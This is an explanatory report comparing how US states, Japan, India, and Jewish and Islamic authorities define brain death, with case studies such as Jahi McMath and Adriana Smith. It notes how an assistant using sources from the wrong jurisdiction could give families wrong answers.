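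Hospitals also disagree about what support includes. Some continue everything, including dialysis, antibiotics and nutrition, while others continue only the ventilator. Under a "no escalation" policy, staff might leave the ventilator running but not replace a bag of blood pressure medicine when it runs out. The patient's heart may then stop before the accommodation period ends. Ludka and colleagues cite a survey in which 10 per cent of neurologists in states without an accommodation law would start intravenous fluids for a brain-dead patient whose family objected on religious grounds, compared with 16 per cent in the four states with such laws. The laws therefore seem to make little difference to what neurologists consider appropriate.

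The AAN's position statement *Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria Guidance* (Lewis, Russell and colleagues, November 2025) replaced its 2019 advice on these disputes. It covers talking to families, responding to objections, pregnancy and public trust. The AAN holds that doctors have no ethical duty to treat someone who has died. It favours a 48-hour accommodation period, according to the Neurocritical Care Society. The AAN also warns that continuing support indefinitely can give families false hope, prolong their grief and deprive the dead of dignity.

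Summaries of the statement differ on what the law outside New Jersey requires after doctors declare death. NEJM Clinician reports that doctors there have no legal obligation to continue support, which is wrong for California, where the law requires it for a brief period. The Neurocritical Care Society's summary says more accurately that no state except New Jersey requires *indefinite* support.

A family in a state with no accommodation law may try to prevent brain death testing. Annelise Camp, aged two, nearly drowned in a Houston hotel pool in May 2026. After three days, doctors at Texas Children's Hospital recommended testing her for brain death, and her parents sued to stop them, partly on religious grounds. According to a law professor interviewed for *Texas family fights for the right to deny brain death testing* (Ma, 2026), Texas does not require hospitals to get consent for the tests,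 but no Texas court appears to have ruled on whether a family can refuse them. *A 2-year-old at the center of a Texas brain-death dispute* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a judge granted the parents a temporary injunction.

Doctors cannot declare brain death without completing the examination, so while an order like this lasts, it has much the same effect as New Jersey's exemption. It also leaves everyone, including the family, uncertain about the patient's condition. Annelise moved to a hospital in New Orleans and then back to Texas, and died on 3 August after staff removed her breathing tube. Ma (2026) reports in *Houston area girl at center of brain death testing debate has died* that it is unclear why staff removed the tube.

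Other cases have ended before a court could settle the question. In 2008 the parents of Motl Brody, a 12-year-old Orthodox Jewish boy with brain cancer, asked a court in Washington, D.C., to block a second examination. The hospital argued that it needed its resources for living children. The boy's heart stopped before the court ruled.

### One patient in Newark, Manhattan and Philadelphia

Suppose a 60-year-old Orthodox Jewish man has had a massive brain haemorrhage. His wife tells the doctors that, according to his religious beliefs, a person is alive as long as the heart beats. (Orthodox rabbis are divided on this.) On 2 March he shows no response in the examination or the apnoea test. With full support, his heart would keep beating until 19 March.

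| | Newark, New Jersey | Manhattan, New York | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status on 3 March | Alive | Dead if the hospital has certified brain death; alive if it has delayed this | Dead |
| Date of death | 19 March | 2 March, or the date of a delayed certification | 2 March |
| Ventilator support | Continues, as for a living patient | Continues for as long as the hospital's accommodation policy allows | The hospital decides; the AAN suggests 48 hours |
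| Insurance | The insurer may not refuse coverage solely because of his beliefs | No equivalent state protection | No equivalent state protection |
| Transfer | No need | Possible if a New Jersey hospital accepts him | Possible if a New Jersey hospital accepts him |

In Newark, his wife's statement gives the physician reason to believe that a declaration of death would violate his beliefs. The doctors can tell her that his brain has stopped working and will not recover, but they cannot declare him dead.

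In Manhattan, how his case is handled depends largely on which hospital he is in. NYC Health's policy for the city's public hospitals follows the state guidelines. Staff must notify the next of kin when they evaluate a patient for brain death and again if they determine that the patient is brain dead, and they must reasonably accommodate a religious objection. His wife should ask how long the hospital will continue support and whether it will certify his death before or after that period.

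Pennsylvania has no accommodation law. His wife could ask the hospital for more time or go to court. Pope lists at least two disputes in 2018 in which families did so with the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.

New Jersey is just across a river from both cities, but a hospital there has to agree to take him, and laws on moving the dead may hinder a transfer once doctors have declared death. The New Jersey act also has no provision for a patient who is already legally dead in another state. His wife would therefore have a better chance if she arranged the transfer before the examination. If a consumer assistant answered her from "American law" without asking where her husband was, she could lose the time she needed to do so.

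### Jahi McMath

Jahi McMath's family arranged a transfer after she was declared dead. She was 13 when she had a cardiac arrest after throat surgery in Oakland, California, in December 2013. Doctors at the hospital declared her brain dead, and a court-appointed neurologist agreed. Her mother, a Christian, believed that Jahi was alive as long as her heart was beating. California's accommodation law did not give the family a right to indefinite support, and the court ruled for the hospital.

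According to the Neurocritical Care Society, the family and the hospital then reached an agreement outside court. The hospital released Jahi's body to the coroner, who released it to her family, and they took her to a New Jersey hospital that had agreed to accept her. Her heart kept beating until June 2018, and in those four and a half years she grew and went through puberty.

This was an exceptionally long time. Son and Setta cite a 1998 review by Alan Shewmon, who found 175 patients whose hearts had kept beating for at least a week after brain death. Only four lasted more than a year. The figures probably underestimate how long the heart can keep beating, because hospitals usually withdraw support soon after declaring death.

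Experts dispute whether she remained brain dead. Shewmon studied her family's videos and concluded that she sometimes moved when her mother asked her to, which a brain-dead patient cannot do. A brain scan in 2014 also showed more preserved tissue than he would have expected. Sceptics reply that these may have been spinal movements that happened to follow a request, and that selected videos cannot rule this out. There is no public record of doctors in New Jersey repeating the full examination, including the apnoea test. In 2017 a California judge allowed her family's malpractice suit to proceed to trial on whether she still met the criteria for brain death, but her heart stopped before a jury could decide.

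Her case therefore does not prove that people can recover from brain death. If Shewmon was right about the videos, the doctors in 2013 may have made a mistake, or some of her brain function may have returned. Her body's long survival is much better established and fits Shewmon's argument that the body can keep working without the brain, but it does not settle whether she was alive.

### Should people be able to choose?

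The American bioethicist Robert Veatch argued that the law should give people more choice than New Jersey does. In his view, doctors can find out which functions a patient has lost, but which loss amounts to death is not a scientific question. It depends on religious and philosophical beliefs about what makes someone a living person. He thought that because reasonable people disagree about this, the state should set a default definition and let people opt out through a conscience clause. Relatives could decide for a patient who had never made a choice.

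Veatch wanted to limit which definitions of death people could choose. As Ludka and colleagues describe his proposal, which the bioethicist Lainie Ross also supports, people could choose circulatory death, brain death or the higher-brain standard. They could not ask doctors to treat them as dead while they were still conscious, or as alive after every relevant function had stopped.

New Jersey's exemption lets people choose only a later legal time of death, and only for religious reasons. Someone can support that law and still reject Veatch's version, which is harder to defend because it also lets people choose an earlier time. A patient who had chosen the higher-brain standard could be legally dead while breathing without a ventilator, and surgeons could then remove their organs without breaking the dead donor rule.

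Limiting the exemption to religion is hard to justify on Veatch's reasoning, since an atheist can also have a considered view that death comes when the heart stops. It would also exclude many families who object. Son and Setta cite records from the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio, where 13 families asked for continued support after brain death between 2005 and 2013. Only five gave religious reasons.

Critics argue that death should mean the same thing for everyone. If one patient is considered dead and another in the same condition is considered alive, families may doubt whether brain death is real, and fewer may agree to organ donation. New Jersey's experience since 1991 suggests that hospitals can work with two standards. However, Son and Setta did not study donation or public trust, so we can't tell from their figures whether the exemption has damaged either.

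Critics also point out that keeping a brain-dead patient on a ventilator is expensive, requires constant care and occupies a bed that someone else may need. David Magnus, a bioethicist at Stanford, told Ma that without a clear line between life and death, intensive care units would lose capacity to treat patients who might recover. This is less of a concern in New Jersey because few people use the exemption, but even one such patient can take a bed someone else needs when a ward is full, and more people might use a broader conscience clause. Making families pay would reduce the burden on everyone else, but then only wealthy families could act on their beliefs.

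The concern about false hope applies to some families more than others. Ludka and colleagues cite a distinction between objections based on misunderstanding, grief and principle. A mother who thinks her son will wake up needs a clear explanation, and one who cannot yet face his death may need a few days. A mother who knows her son will never wake but believes he is alive has no false hope to correct, and more time or information is unlikely to change her mind.

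*Death pluralism*, however, cites a review of 43 studies whose 18,603 participants generally did not understand the basic facts of brain death or its legal status. A conscience clause would therefore need a way to make sure people understood what they were choosing.

In late 2023, Ludka and colleagues surveyed 1,386 Americans after teaching them about brain death with a two-minute video. Participants answered an average of 4.4 out of five questions correctly on a test of their understanding. The researchers then described a patient whose family rejected the diagnosis. About 42 per cent of participants agreed that the hospital should have to continue treatment, but only 24 per cent would want it for themselves. Even among those who knew that the patient was legally dead, 34 per cent would require the hospital to continue. Seventy-two per cent of all participants thought that the family should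 pay.

This is reasonable evidence that many people would tolerate an opt-out they would not use. The answers may not be very stable, because nearly a third of those who wanted treatment to continue did not choose the ventilator, and without it the heart would soon stop.

The Uniform Law Commission considered a conscience clause before it paused its revision of the uniform act. The Catholic Medical Association supported one on grounds of religious freedom, while the American Society of Transplant Surgeons and several state hospital associations opposed it.

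### Support during pregnancy

A hospital may also continue support after brain death because the patient is pregnant, even if the family wants it to stop. Adriana Smith, a 30-year-old nurse in Georgia, was about nine weeks pregnant when doctors declared her brain dead in February 2025. Her mother said staff at Emory University Hospital told her the state's abortion law required them to continue support so that the fetus could develop. Doctors delivered a boy by emergency caesarean section on 13 June and removed Smith from the ventilator four days later.

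It is unclear whether any law required this. Georgia bans most abortions once doctors can detect fetal cardiac activity, at about six weeks, and treats the embryo as a legal person for some purposes. The Nightly's *Adriana Smith* reports that the state attorney general's office said the ban did not apply, because "removing life support is not an action with the purpose to terminate a pregnancy". Emory said only that it had considered the abortion laws and "all other applicable laws".

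Georgia also restricts living wills during pregnancy. *Under Georgia's abortion law, mothers' end-of-life wishes can be overruled* (Prabhu, 2025) reports that doctors may withdraw support before the fetus is viable, at around 22 to 24 weeks, but not afterwards, regardless of the woman's living will. Nobody has said publicly whether Smith had a living will. A law professor told Prabhu that a hospital unsure of its duties would probably rather risk a malpractice suit than a criminal charge. Smith's mother first said the family had been given no choice, but later said they had intended to continue support until the birth.

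Marlise Muñoz was 14 weeks pregnant when she collapsed at home in Texas in November 2013, and doctors at a Fort Worth hospital found that she was brain dead. Her husband and parents wanted the ventilator turned off. The hospital refused, citing a state law that barred doctors from withdrawing life-sustaining treatment from a pregnant patient. Her husband went to court, and in January 2014 a judge ruled that the law did not apply to Muñoz because she was dead. The hospital turned off the ventilator two days later.

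Both women were legally dead, but this settled the matter only in Texas. The law there protected treatment for a patient, and the judge held that a dead woman was no longer a patient. In Georgia the concern was whether stopping the ventilator would unlawfully harm the fetus, which remained an open question even though Smith was dead. The Muñoz ruling would not necessarily protect a Texas hospital today, because it came from a trial court and the state has since banned most abortions.

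Under the 2023 American guideline, as Fitzsimmons and colleagues describe it, doctors can declare a pregnant patient brain dead, and the person who speaks for the patient may then choose to continue or stop support in light of the patient's earlier wishes. A hospital that fears prosecution may not feel free to follow the guideline.

News coverage of Smith's case often gave the wrong impression of when she died. KFF Health News' *A Brain-Dead Pregnant Woman Was Kept Alive in Georgia* reports that she "was removed from a ventilator in June and died", although doctors had declared her dead in February. A language model trained on such reports may give June as the date of her death, and may tell a family in a similar position that their daughter is still alive.

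## Japan and India, where the law ties brain death to organ donation

In Japan, whether brain death counts as legal death depends on the decision to donate organs, rather than on the patient's religious beliefs, as it can in New Jersey. Japanese doctors can make a legal determination of brain death only as a step towards donation. If the family declines, a patient whose brain has stopped working is legally alive until the heart stops. India's position is less clear. Its transplant act counts a person as dead after brainstem death whether or not they will donate, but many doctors believe they can act on that definition only when the family agrees to donation.

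### Japan's Organ Transplant Law

Japan's parliament passed the Organ Transplant Law in 1997 after a decade of national debate. According to *Conscience in health care and the definitions of death*, the law recognized brain death only in people who had agreed to donate and whose families did not refuse. For everyone else, the legal standard was still the stopping of the heart and lungs. Donors had to have agreed in writing at age 15 or older, so younger children could not donate. *Current status of pediatric transplantation in Japan* notes that children with failing organs had to rely on living donors or very expensive operations abroad.

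Japan's parliament revised the law in July 2009, and the main changes took effect on 17 July 2010, according to *Organ donation after extracorporeal cardiopulmonary resuscitation*. Families can now agree to donation when the patient's wishes are unknown, and children under 15 can donate with their family's written consent. The family can block a donation the patient wanted, but cannot approve one the patient refused. *Cultural sensitivity in brain death determination* (Terunuma and Mathis, 2021) adds that doctors must consult the family before any testing.

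Donation became much more common after the revision. *In-hospital systems for organ donation after brain death in Japan* reports 86 brain-dead donors before the revision and a total of 1,064 by the end of 2024. Family consent was the basis for 843 of the donations since the revision, or about 86 per cent.

In practice, Japan's 2009 law treats brain death as legal death only for organ donation (Terunuma and Mathis). Newspapers at the time described a broader change. Yamaguchi (2009) reported that the law defined brain death as legal death for the first time. The Mainichi Daily News (2009) reported the same, but added that the bill's sponsor had told parliament the provisions would apply only to organ donation.

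### Clinical diagnosis and legal determination

A Japanese doctor who calls a patient brain dead may be referring to a clinical diagnosis or a legal determination. According to Natori (2011), in *Legal Determination of Brain Death*, individual doctors make the clinical diagnosis at their own discretion, while the legal determination follows a fixed procedure and presupposes organ donation.

*Simulation-based training for determination of brain death by pediatric healthcare providers* describes the procedure in Japan. Doctors first check for coma, loss of the brainstem reflexes, a flat EEG and every other criterion except the apnea test. If the patient meets them all, the doctors must offer the family the option of donation. The legal determination begins only if the family agrees. At least two specialists then carry out the full examination, with the apnea test last, and repeat it at least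 six hours later, or 24 hours later for a child under six. The patient is legally dead once the second examination is complete.

Japan requires a flat EEG, so a patient whose brainstem has failed but whose hemispheres still show electrical activity would not qualify as brain dead there, although British doctors could declare the same patient dead.

Natori also lists people for whom doctors may not make a legal determination of brain death, including anyone who has refused to donate, anyone under 18 who the hospital suspects is a victim of abuse, and people whose intellectual disability makes it hard for them to express their wishes about donation. These exclusions exist to prevent improper donations and do not depend on the state of the brain. For example, they keep abusive parents from speaking for their child. But because the law ties brain death to donation, they also limit who can be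 legally brain dead.

When no donation is planned, doctors usually have no reason to go beyond the clinical diagnosis. The family may therefore hear the words "brain dead" about a patient who has never had an apnea test. Natori reports that the revised official guidelines dropped the term "clinical brain death" partly because doctors were using it for diagnoses based on their own criteria, and partly because some patients who met all the other criteria could still breathe on their own.

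### Why Japan kept two standards

Distrust of transplant surgeons is part of the explanation. In 1968 the surgeon Juro Wada performed Japan's first heart transplant from a brain-dead donor and was accused of murder. Wada was never convicted, but Terunuma and Mathis write that claims of corruption in the donor's treatment and diagnosis were widely publicized, and they think the public is still uneasy as a result. In the 1980s the journalist Takashi Tachibana raised a scientific objection, arguing that the Japanese criteria could show only that the brain's observable functions had stopped, not that all its cells had died.

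Other objections concern the concept of death. In *The Meaning of Brain Death*, Johnson quotes the philosopher Masahiro Morioka on the many Japanese people who cannot see a warm, moist body as a corpse. They believe the body is an essential part of the person, so someone can lose all consciousness and reason and still be alive. Better testing would not answer this objection, because people who hold it can accept that the doctors are right about the brain.

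Japan's donor card lets people act on that belief. According to Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, the holder can agree to donate after either brain death or cardiac arrest, agree to donate only after cardiac arrest, or refuse to donate. Someone who chooses the second option can donate organs without being declared brain dead.

Critics call the result a double standard. Suppose two men have the same injury and the same findings. One family agrees to donation, and that man is legally dead that day. The other family declines, and the second man is legally alive until his heart stops several days later. If loss of brain function is death, the second man was already dead while the law classified him as alive. If it is not, surgeons ended the first man's life by removing his organs, and they met the dead donor rule only because the law classified him as dead.

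Johnson defends Japan's approach as "a better way" because it lets people choose and makes the link with donation explicit. It could also avoid disputes in which a family neither accepts brain death nor wants to donate. The approach resembles Robert Veatch's conscience clause but with the opposite default, since Japan uses the circulatory definition of death unless someone opts for brain death.

This defence fits the 1997 law better than the current one. Johnson describes the original rule, under which donors had to choose brain death for themselves. Most donors now leave the choice to their families, and some may never have thought about it. Veatch was willing to let relatives decide in such cases, but anyone who values the Japanese system for respecting each person's own view of death has had less reason to do so since 2010.

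### India's transplantation act

India adopted the brainstem standard, which Britain also uses, through the Transplantation of Human Organs Act of 1994. The National Organ and Tissue Transplant Organization's *National Guidelines on Brain Stem Death Certification* (2026) set out the relevant sections of the Act. A patient is brainstem dead once all brainstem functions have permanently stopped and a medical board has certified this. A "deceased person" is someone in whom all evidence of life has permanently disappeared, either through brainstem death or "in a cardio-pulmonary sense".

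The board normally has four members: the doctor in charge of the hospital, an authorised specialist, a neurologist or neurosurgeon, and the doctor treating the patient. The act's rules allow substitutes if no neurologist or neurosurgeon is available. The board carries out two sets of tests, at least six hours apart for adults. The guidelines recommend recording the end of the second set as the time of death. Ancillary tests are optional.

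The official certificate does not depend on donation either. The board members who sign SOTTO Goa's *Form 10 for Certification of Brain Stem Death* (2024) certify that the patient "is dead" because the brainstem has permanently and irreversibly stopped working, and their declaration does not mention organs.

India's Supreme Court has left the brain-stem death standard in place. The South First's *Supreme Court rejects challenge to brain-stem death definition, urges expert review* (2025) reports that S. Ganapathy, a neurosurgeon from Kerala, alleged in a petition that hospitals were certifying poor patients too early in order to take their organs. The court said a wrongful certification could be negligent but did not make the law unconstitutional. Medical Dialogues' *Supreme Court orders AIIMS panel to review brain death certification methods* reports that the court later asked an expert panel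 whether the additional tests Ganapathy proposed would be safe and practical.

### When an Indian family declines donation

The difficulty comes from the Registration of Births and Deaths Act of 1969, which governs death certificates. It defines death as the "permanent disappearance of all evidence of life" and does not mention the brain. A beating heart seems to count as evidence of life, so a patient who is dead under the other act could still be alive under this one.

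The 2026 guidelines give conflicting answers on whether a hospital may stop the ventilator when the family refuses donation. The chapter on legal definitions argues that it may, because a specific law prevails over a general one. Under this interpretation, a death that the board has certified can be registered whether or not the family donates, and the hospital may then stop the ventilator under its own and the state's procedures. The chapter acknowledges that this is an interpretation and that no nationwide statute requires it. The chapter on ethics says that doctors are "legally barred from withdrawing the ventilator" if the family refuses, and could face charges of negligence or murder. A legal commentary from Conventus Law takes the same position as the ethics chapter, in wording so similar that the two should not count as independent opinions.

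The first reading fits the text of the transplant act better, since the act's definition of a deceased person has no exception for people who will not donate. But a statute's definitions usually apply only for that statute's purposes, and this act's purpose is transplantation. So although the first reading is a good legal argument, a doctor deciding whether to turn off a ventilator may reasonably want more protection.

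Many doctors avoid the problem by leaving the diagnosis unfinished. Mohamed (2019) quotes a common concern that intensive care doctors do not want to perform the second set of tests unless the family has verbally agreed to donate. Without these tests, the board cannot certify brainstem death, and the patient remains legally alive. In practice, this resembles the Japanese system, although the Indian parliament never chose it. Shroff (2020), in *Ground realities in brain death certification*, describes the practice as widespread and argues for separating brainstem death from donation. Shroff also cites guidance that India's military hospitals should continue the same level of treatment if relatives refuse donation after the second set of tests.

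This affects most brain-dead patients. In a prospective study that the guidelines cite, 55 of 2,820 intensive care patients were brain dead, and only 16 of them became donors. Some of the other 39 were medically unsuitable, so some families face this uncertainty without having refused donation.

Doctors also cannot easily treat the decision as ordinary withdrawal of life support. India's Supreme Court has set out a procedure for withdrawing it from terminally ill patients who are still alive. *After Harish Rana's 'right to die', SC now hears a case* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that the court first permitted withdrawal in March 2026, for Harish Rana, a 32-year-old who had been comatose for over 12 years. The guidelines' ethics chapter rejects using the court's procedure for a brain-dead patient because the patient is already dead, but it warns that other laws may treat the patient as alive. If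 they do, the procedure for living patients ought to be available.

### Kerala's order and the national guidelines

Kerala has gone furthest towards resolving the conflict. In January 2020 its health department issued an order that included brainstem death in the registration act's definition of death. The order applies only in Kerala, and the national guidelines call for legislation to extend the rule to the whole country.

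In November 2025, in *Indian Society of Organ Transplantation versus Union of India & Ors*, the Supreme Court of India asked the central government to consider a smaller change, adding a column to two death registration forms. The column would record whether the person had suffered brainstem death and, if so, whether relatives had been offered the option to donate. This would make brainstem death easier to register, but it would not change the 1969 definition or settle when doctors may stop a ventilator.

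According to the judgment, Karnataka, Telangana, Andhra Pradesh and Manipur had not yet adopted the 2014 transplant rules, which contain the detailed certification procedure. An answer based on Indian law may therefore also need to be checked against the rules in the relevant state.

The national guidelines followed in August 2026. In October the central government asked states to make sure hospitals follow them (Bajeli-Datt, 2026, *Centre asks states to ensure hospitals follow national guidelines for brain death*). This should make the tests and paperwork more consistent, but it cannot settle what happens when a family declines donation, because hospitals can cite the guidelines for either answer.

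The government's reasons for promoting the guidelines may also make some families suspicious. Under the guidelines, considerations about donation must never influence the diagnosis. Anil Kumar, who directs the national transplant organisation, told Bajeli-Datt that wider use of them "will promote deceased organ donation in the country". Wider use could increase donation without donation influencing any diagnosis, but trust is already low. In a survey from northern India that the guidelines cite, 95.7 per cent of respondents believed illegal organ trading took place in the country.

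### One question in both countries

Suppose a woman writes to a consumer assistant: "The doctors say my father is brain dead and we do not want to donate. What happens now?"

An assistant relying on British or American sources would probably tell her that her father is legally dead, that declining donation does not change this, and that the hospital will soon turn off the ventilator, perhaps after giving the family some time. That answer would be reasonable in London and most American states.

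In Osaka, it would be wrong from the first sentence, because her father is legally alive. The family's refusal means doctors will not legally determine brain death, so his date of death will be the day his heart stops. The doctors probably mean that he meets the clinical criteria for brain death, and she can ask whether they have tested his breathing. Any decision about the ventilator concerns a living patient, and the Organ Transplant Law does not settle it, so she should ask what the hospital's policy on ending treatment allows. If the assistant told her he was already dead, she might not realise there was still a decision to discuss.

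In Chennai, the assistant would first need to know whether the board had completed both sets of tests and signed Form 10. If not, her father has not been certified dead, whatever the doctors said in conversation. If the board has done both, he has been certified dead, but the hospital may still refuse to stop the ventilator. She should ask what time of death the hospital will record, whether it will stop support without donation, and who will pay if support continues. In Kochi, she could also ask how the hospital applies Kerala's 2020 order.

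In both countries, the family can block organ donation. In India, any one near relative can veto it, so the woman does not need her brothers' agreement.

British sources are especially likely to mislead an assistant about India, because both countries use the brainstem standard. The assistant could describe the tests correctly but wrongly assume that Indian doctors are as free as British doctors to stop the ventilator. An answer based on American sources may instead describe continued support as an accommodation for the family, when an Indian hospital may be continuing because its doctors fear prosecution, even though the family wants them to stop.

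Recent official sources can also be wrong about other countries. The National Organ and Tissue Transplant Organization's 2026 guidelines state that organ donors in Japan must consent in advance to the determination of brain death, but this has not been required since 2010. An assistant that repeated this error could tell a Japanese family that their father cannot donate because he never signed a card, even though the family can now make that decision.

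## Jewish and Islamic rulings on brain death, and AI measurements offered as evidence

Rabbis have debated brain death since the first heart transplants, and Muslim jurists since the early 1980s. Respected authorities within each religion still disagree, so one may consider a patient on a ventilator dead while another considers the same patient alive, whatever the local law. A computer scientist has asked whether AI systems that search brain recordings for signs of awareness could count as evidence in the Islamic debate.

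### Breath or heartbeat in Jewish law

The dispute is mainly among Orthodox rabbis, who look for guidance in the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law. One passage concerns a person buried under a collapsed building on the Sabbath, when rescuers may dig only for someone who is still alive. To find out, some rabbis of the Talmud said, rescuers must uncover the body as far as the nose, while others said as far as the heart. The passage adds that rescuers who reach the head first need to check only the nose, and cites a verse in Genesis about the breath of life in the nostrils.

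Rabbis who use breath as the criterion hold that a person is dead once they can never again breathe unaided. They do not count a ventilator moving air through the lungs as breathing. The brainstem drives breathing, so brain death matters on this view mainly because the brainstem's destruction shows that breathing will not return. Supporters also compare a brain-dead patient to someone who has been beheaded. Under an ancient ruling, movement in a beheaded body is no more a sign of life than the twitching of a lizard's severed tail, and supporters view the patient's heartbeat the same way.

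Other rabbis hold that a person is alive as long as the heart beats. The passage about the collapsed building is consistent with their view, because checking the nose may have been only the rescuers' test for life, not the criterion for being alive.

The Sydney Beth Din (2015), a rabbinical court in Australia, lists Moshe Feinstein, Ovadiah Yosef and Shlomo Amar among the authorities who accept brain death. Eliezer Waldenberg, Yosef Shalom Elyashiv and Shmuel Wosner held that a person is not dead until the heart stops. Rabbis still argue about what Feinstein believed, and the court relies on his son's account. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach held that death requires the destruction of the entire brain, which is hard to establish, so a patient whom doctors call brain dead may be either dying or dead. He reportedly referred would-be organ donors to rabbis who accepted brain death.

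Rabbinical organisations have responded differently to the dispute over brain death. Marc Angel, in *Brain-Stem Death and Organ Donation*, recalls that as president of the Rabbinical Council of America in the early 1990s he commissioned a health care proxy form from Rabbi Moshe Tendler, who concluded that brainstem death was death in Jewish law. The council's *Brain Stem Death and Jewish Law* (2011) took no official position and left each rabbi to decide. It listed J. David Bleich, who did not join New York's recommendation on accommodation, among those who reject brain death as a definition of death. According to BioEdge, the London Beth Din has held that only cardiorespiratory death is definitive and that most authorities worldwide agree.

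The Sydney court declined to decide which definition is correct and allows each person to follow either one after consulting their own rabbi. Australia's organ donation authority agreed that Jewish donors who accept brain death could have an additional scan in every case, with observers from the court at the tests.

### How Israel wrote the dispute into law

In 1969 Feinstein and Israel's chief rabbi, Isser Yehuda Unterman, considered a heart transplant the murder of both donor and recipient. By 1986 about 80 per cent of recipients survived at least a year, and Israel's health ministry asked the Chief Rabbinate whether Jewish law allowed the operation. *Heart Transplants in Israel* (1986), the ruling of the Chief Rabbinate Council of Israel, permitted it at one Jerusalem hospital, on the breath-based view of death. The conditions included having a representative of the rabbinate on the team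 that established the donor's death, and an objective test of the brainstem in addition to the bedside examination.

The test was the brainstem auditory evoked response, in which a machine plays clicks into the ear and records the electrical waves that follow. The first wave comes from the auditory nerve and later ones from the brainstem. Under the hospital's protocol, the test proved brainstem death only if the first wave appeared, which showed that the sound had reached the nerve, and no others did, which showed that the brainstem had not responded. If the first wave was missing, perhaps because the patient was deaf, doctors could not consider the patient dead until the heart stopped, unless the authorities later approved another test.

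The Knesset's *Cerebro-Respiratory Death Act, 2008*, better known in English as the Brain-Respiratory Death Act, made an instrument test compulsory for every declaration of brain death in Israel. Doctors must know the cause of the injury and show that the patient cannot breathe and that the whole brain, including the brainstem, has irreversibly stopped working. They then confirm this with one of several listed tests, including the auditory test and scans of blood flow. Two accredited doctors must determine death, and neither may be directly treating the patient or work in transplantation.

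A committee of ten accredits the doctors who establish death and inspects hospitals' procedures. The doctors' training must cover Jewish law as well as medicine and ethics. Three of the committee's members are rabbis recommended by the Chief Rabbinate, and at least one of the three is also a doctor. This gives rabbis a say in how doctors establish death, but it doesn't require a representative of the rabbinate on each team, whereas the 1986 decision did.

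The Act also protects people who reject brain death. Before testing, the doctor must tell the family and take account of any wishes the patient has put in writing. If the relatives then report that the determination conflicts with the patient's "religion or worldview", the hospital may not disconnect the ventilator until the heart stops. This accommodation has no time limit and covers secular objections too, but unlike a patient under New Jersey's exemption, the patient is legally dead from the time of the determination.

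Ovadiah Yosef helped secure both parts of this compromise. On the morning of the final vote, he ruled that brain death is death if trustworthy people, including experts in Jewish law, check that doctors have followed the proper steps. The ruling, which Amar also signed, affirms that families who disagree may insist on continued ventilation (Amar and Yosef, *Rabbinic Ruling*, 2008). Avraham Steinberg, a rabbi and doctor who was present, reports that Yosef told the Shas party's members of parliament to support the bill. A party that followed Elyashiv voted against it but let it pass. In *Cerebro-Respiratory Death and Organ Donation for Transplantation* (2009), the Chief Rabbinate Council of Israel certified that the Act met the rabbinate's 1986 requirements and asked doctors to respect families who followed other rabbis.

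Jotkowitz, a doctor at Ben-Gurion University, presents the Act as a successful compromise between religious and secular politicians, while *Israel's new brain-respiratory death act* doubts its wisdom and practical effect. The early results supported the critics. Declarations of brain death fell at first because hospitals lacked accredited doctors and could not always perform the required tests, according to *Brain Death Determination in Israel* (2022). In 2010 hospitals made no determination in 33 cases because they could not complete a test, and in 26 because relatives objected. By 2019 those figures had fallen to two and five, after more training, a wider choice of tests and legal advice on interpreting patients' wishes.

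Families' consent to organ donation rose from 49 to 60 per cent over the same period. The rabbinate's support may have contributed, but there was no comparison group to help rule out other causes.

### The Islamic positions

In Islamic thought, death is the departure of the soul from the body, but the Qur'an gives no medical test for it. Classical jurists relied on visible signs. *A study of the fatawa on brain stem death* lists nine, including stopped breathing, staring eyes and sunken temples. A stopped heart is not on the list, although jurists took a pulse as proof of life. Ahmad (2026), in *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law*, sorts modern Sunni opinion into three positions: brain death is death, brain death is not death, and jurists should give no binding ruling.

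The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Life-Support Equipment* is the most influential statement that brain death is death. The academy belongs to what is now the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an association of states. It met in Amman on 11–16 October 1986 and resolved that a person is dead in Islamic law if doctors confirm either that the heart and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or that all brain activity has irreversibly stopped and the brain has begun to degenerate. Doctors may then remove the ventilator even if the heart is still beating. Jordan's Iftaa' Board adopted the same rule in 1988. The late Yusuf al-Qaradawi, who led the European Council for Fatwa and Research, also equated brain death with death, according to *When can Muslims withdraw or withhold life support*.

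According to Ahmad, many scholars of the Deobandi and Barelvi movements in South Asia take the opposing position that a body with a beating heart is alive. Rady and Verheijde (2016), in *A Response to the Legitimacy of Brain Death in Islam*, argue that the Qur'an does define death, as the disintegration of the body, and that brain death is a concept devised to obtain organs. Hussain, an anaesthetist in Manchester, objects that British practice does not meet the strict conditions of the 1986 resolution. His objection is serious even for Muslims who accept the resolution, because the British examination shows that the brainstem has stopped working but does not show that the brain has begun to degenerate.

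Supporters of giving no ruling cite a verse in which God tells people that they have been given little knowledge of the soul. On this view, no evidence could ever establish that the soul has left. Ahmad names no council that has adopted this position. Some official bodies have instead delayed a decision because they thought more evidence could help. Kuwait's ministry of religious affairs accepted in 1981 that doctors could turn off the ventilator after brain death, then withdrew its approval three years later until there was better medical evidence (Grundmann, 2004, *Shari`ah, Brain Death, and Organ Transplantation*). In *Life-Support Equipment* (1985), the OIC's International Islamic Fiqh Academy postponed its own ruling to study the subject further.

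### What the 1980s resolutions decided

Ahmad's three positions omit the view that the patient is still alive but doctors may stop the ventilator. A separate academy, part of the Muslim World League, adopted this view in Mecca on 17–21 October 1987. The Arabic text of its ruling in IslamOnline's *رفع أجهزة الإنعاش عن الميت إكلينيكيا* allows doctors to remove the ventilator once three specialists agree that all brain functions have irreversibly stopped. But the patient is not dead in Islamic law until breathing and heartbeat have completely stopped after the ventilator is removed. Inheritance and the other legal effects of death must wait until then.

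The Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences discussed brain death in Kuwait on 15–17 January 1985. One paper, *نهاية حياة الإنسان* (1985), argued that nobody is dead while any sign of life remains, whatever doctors say about the brain. Grundmann reports that the organisation instead compared the brain-dead patient to a person who still moves briefly after beheading, a comparison some rabbis also make, and that it let some legal effects of death begin at brain death and others only when circulation stopped.

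Later summaries often confuse these decisions. Ahmad dates the Kuwait decision to 1986 and the OIC academy's to 1987, each a year too late. The second error could lead readers to the wrong resolution, because the academy resolution from 1987 is the one from Mecca, which reached the opposite conclusion about death. *When can Muslims withdraw or withhold life support* attributes the Mecca academy's conditions to the OIC academy, whose resolution does not contain them.

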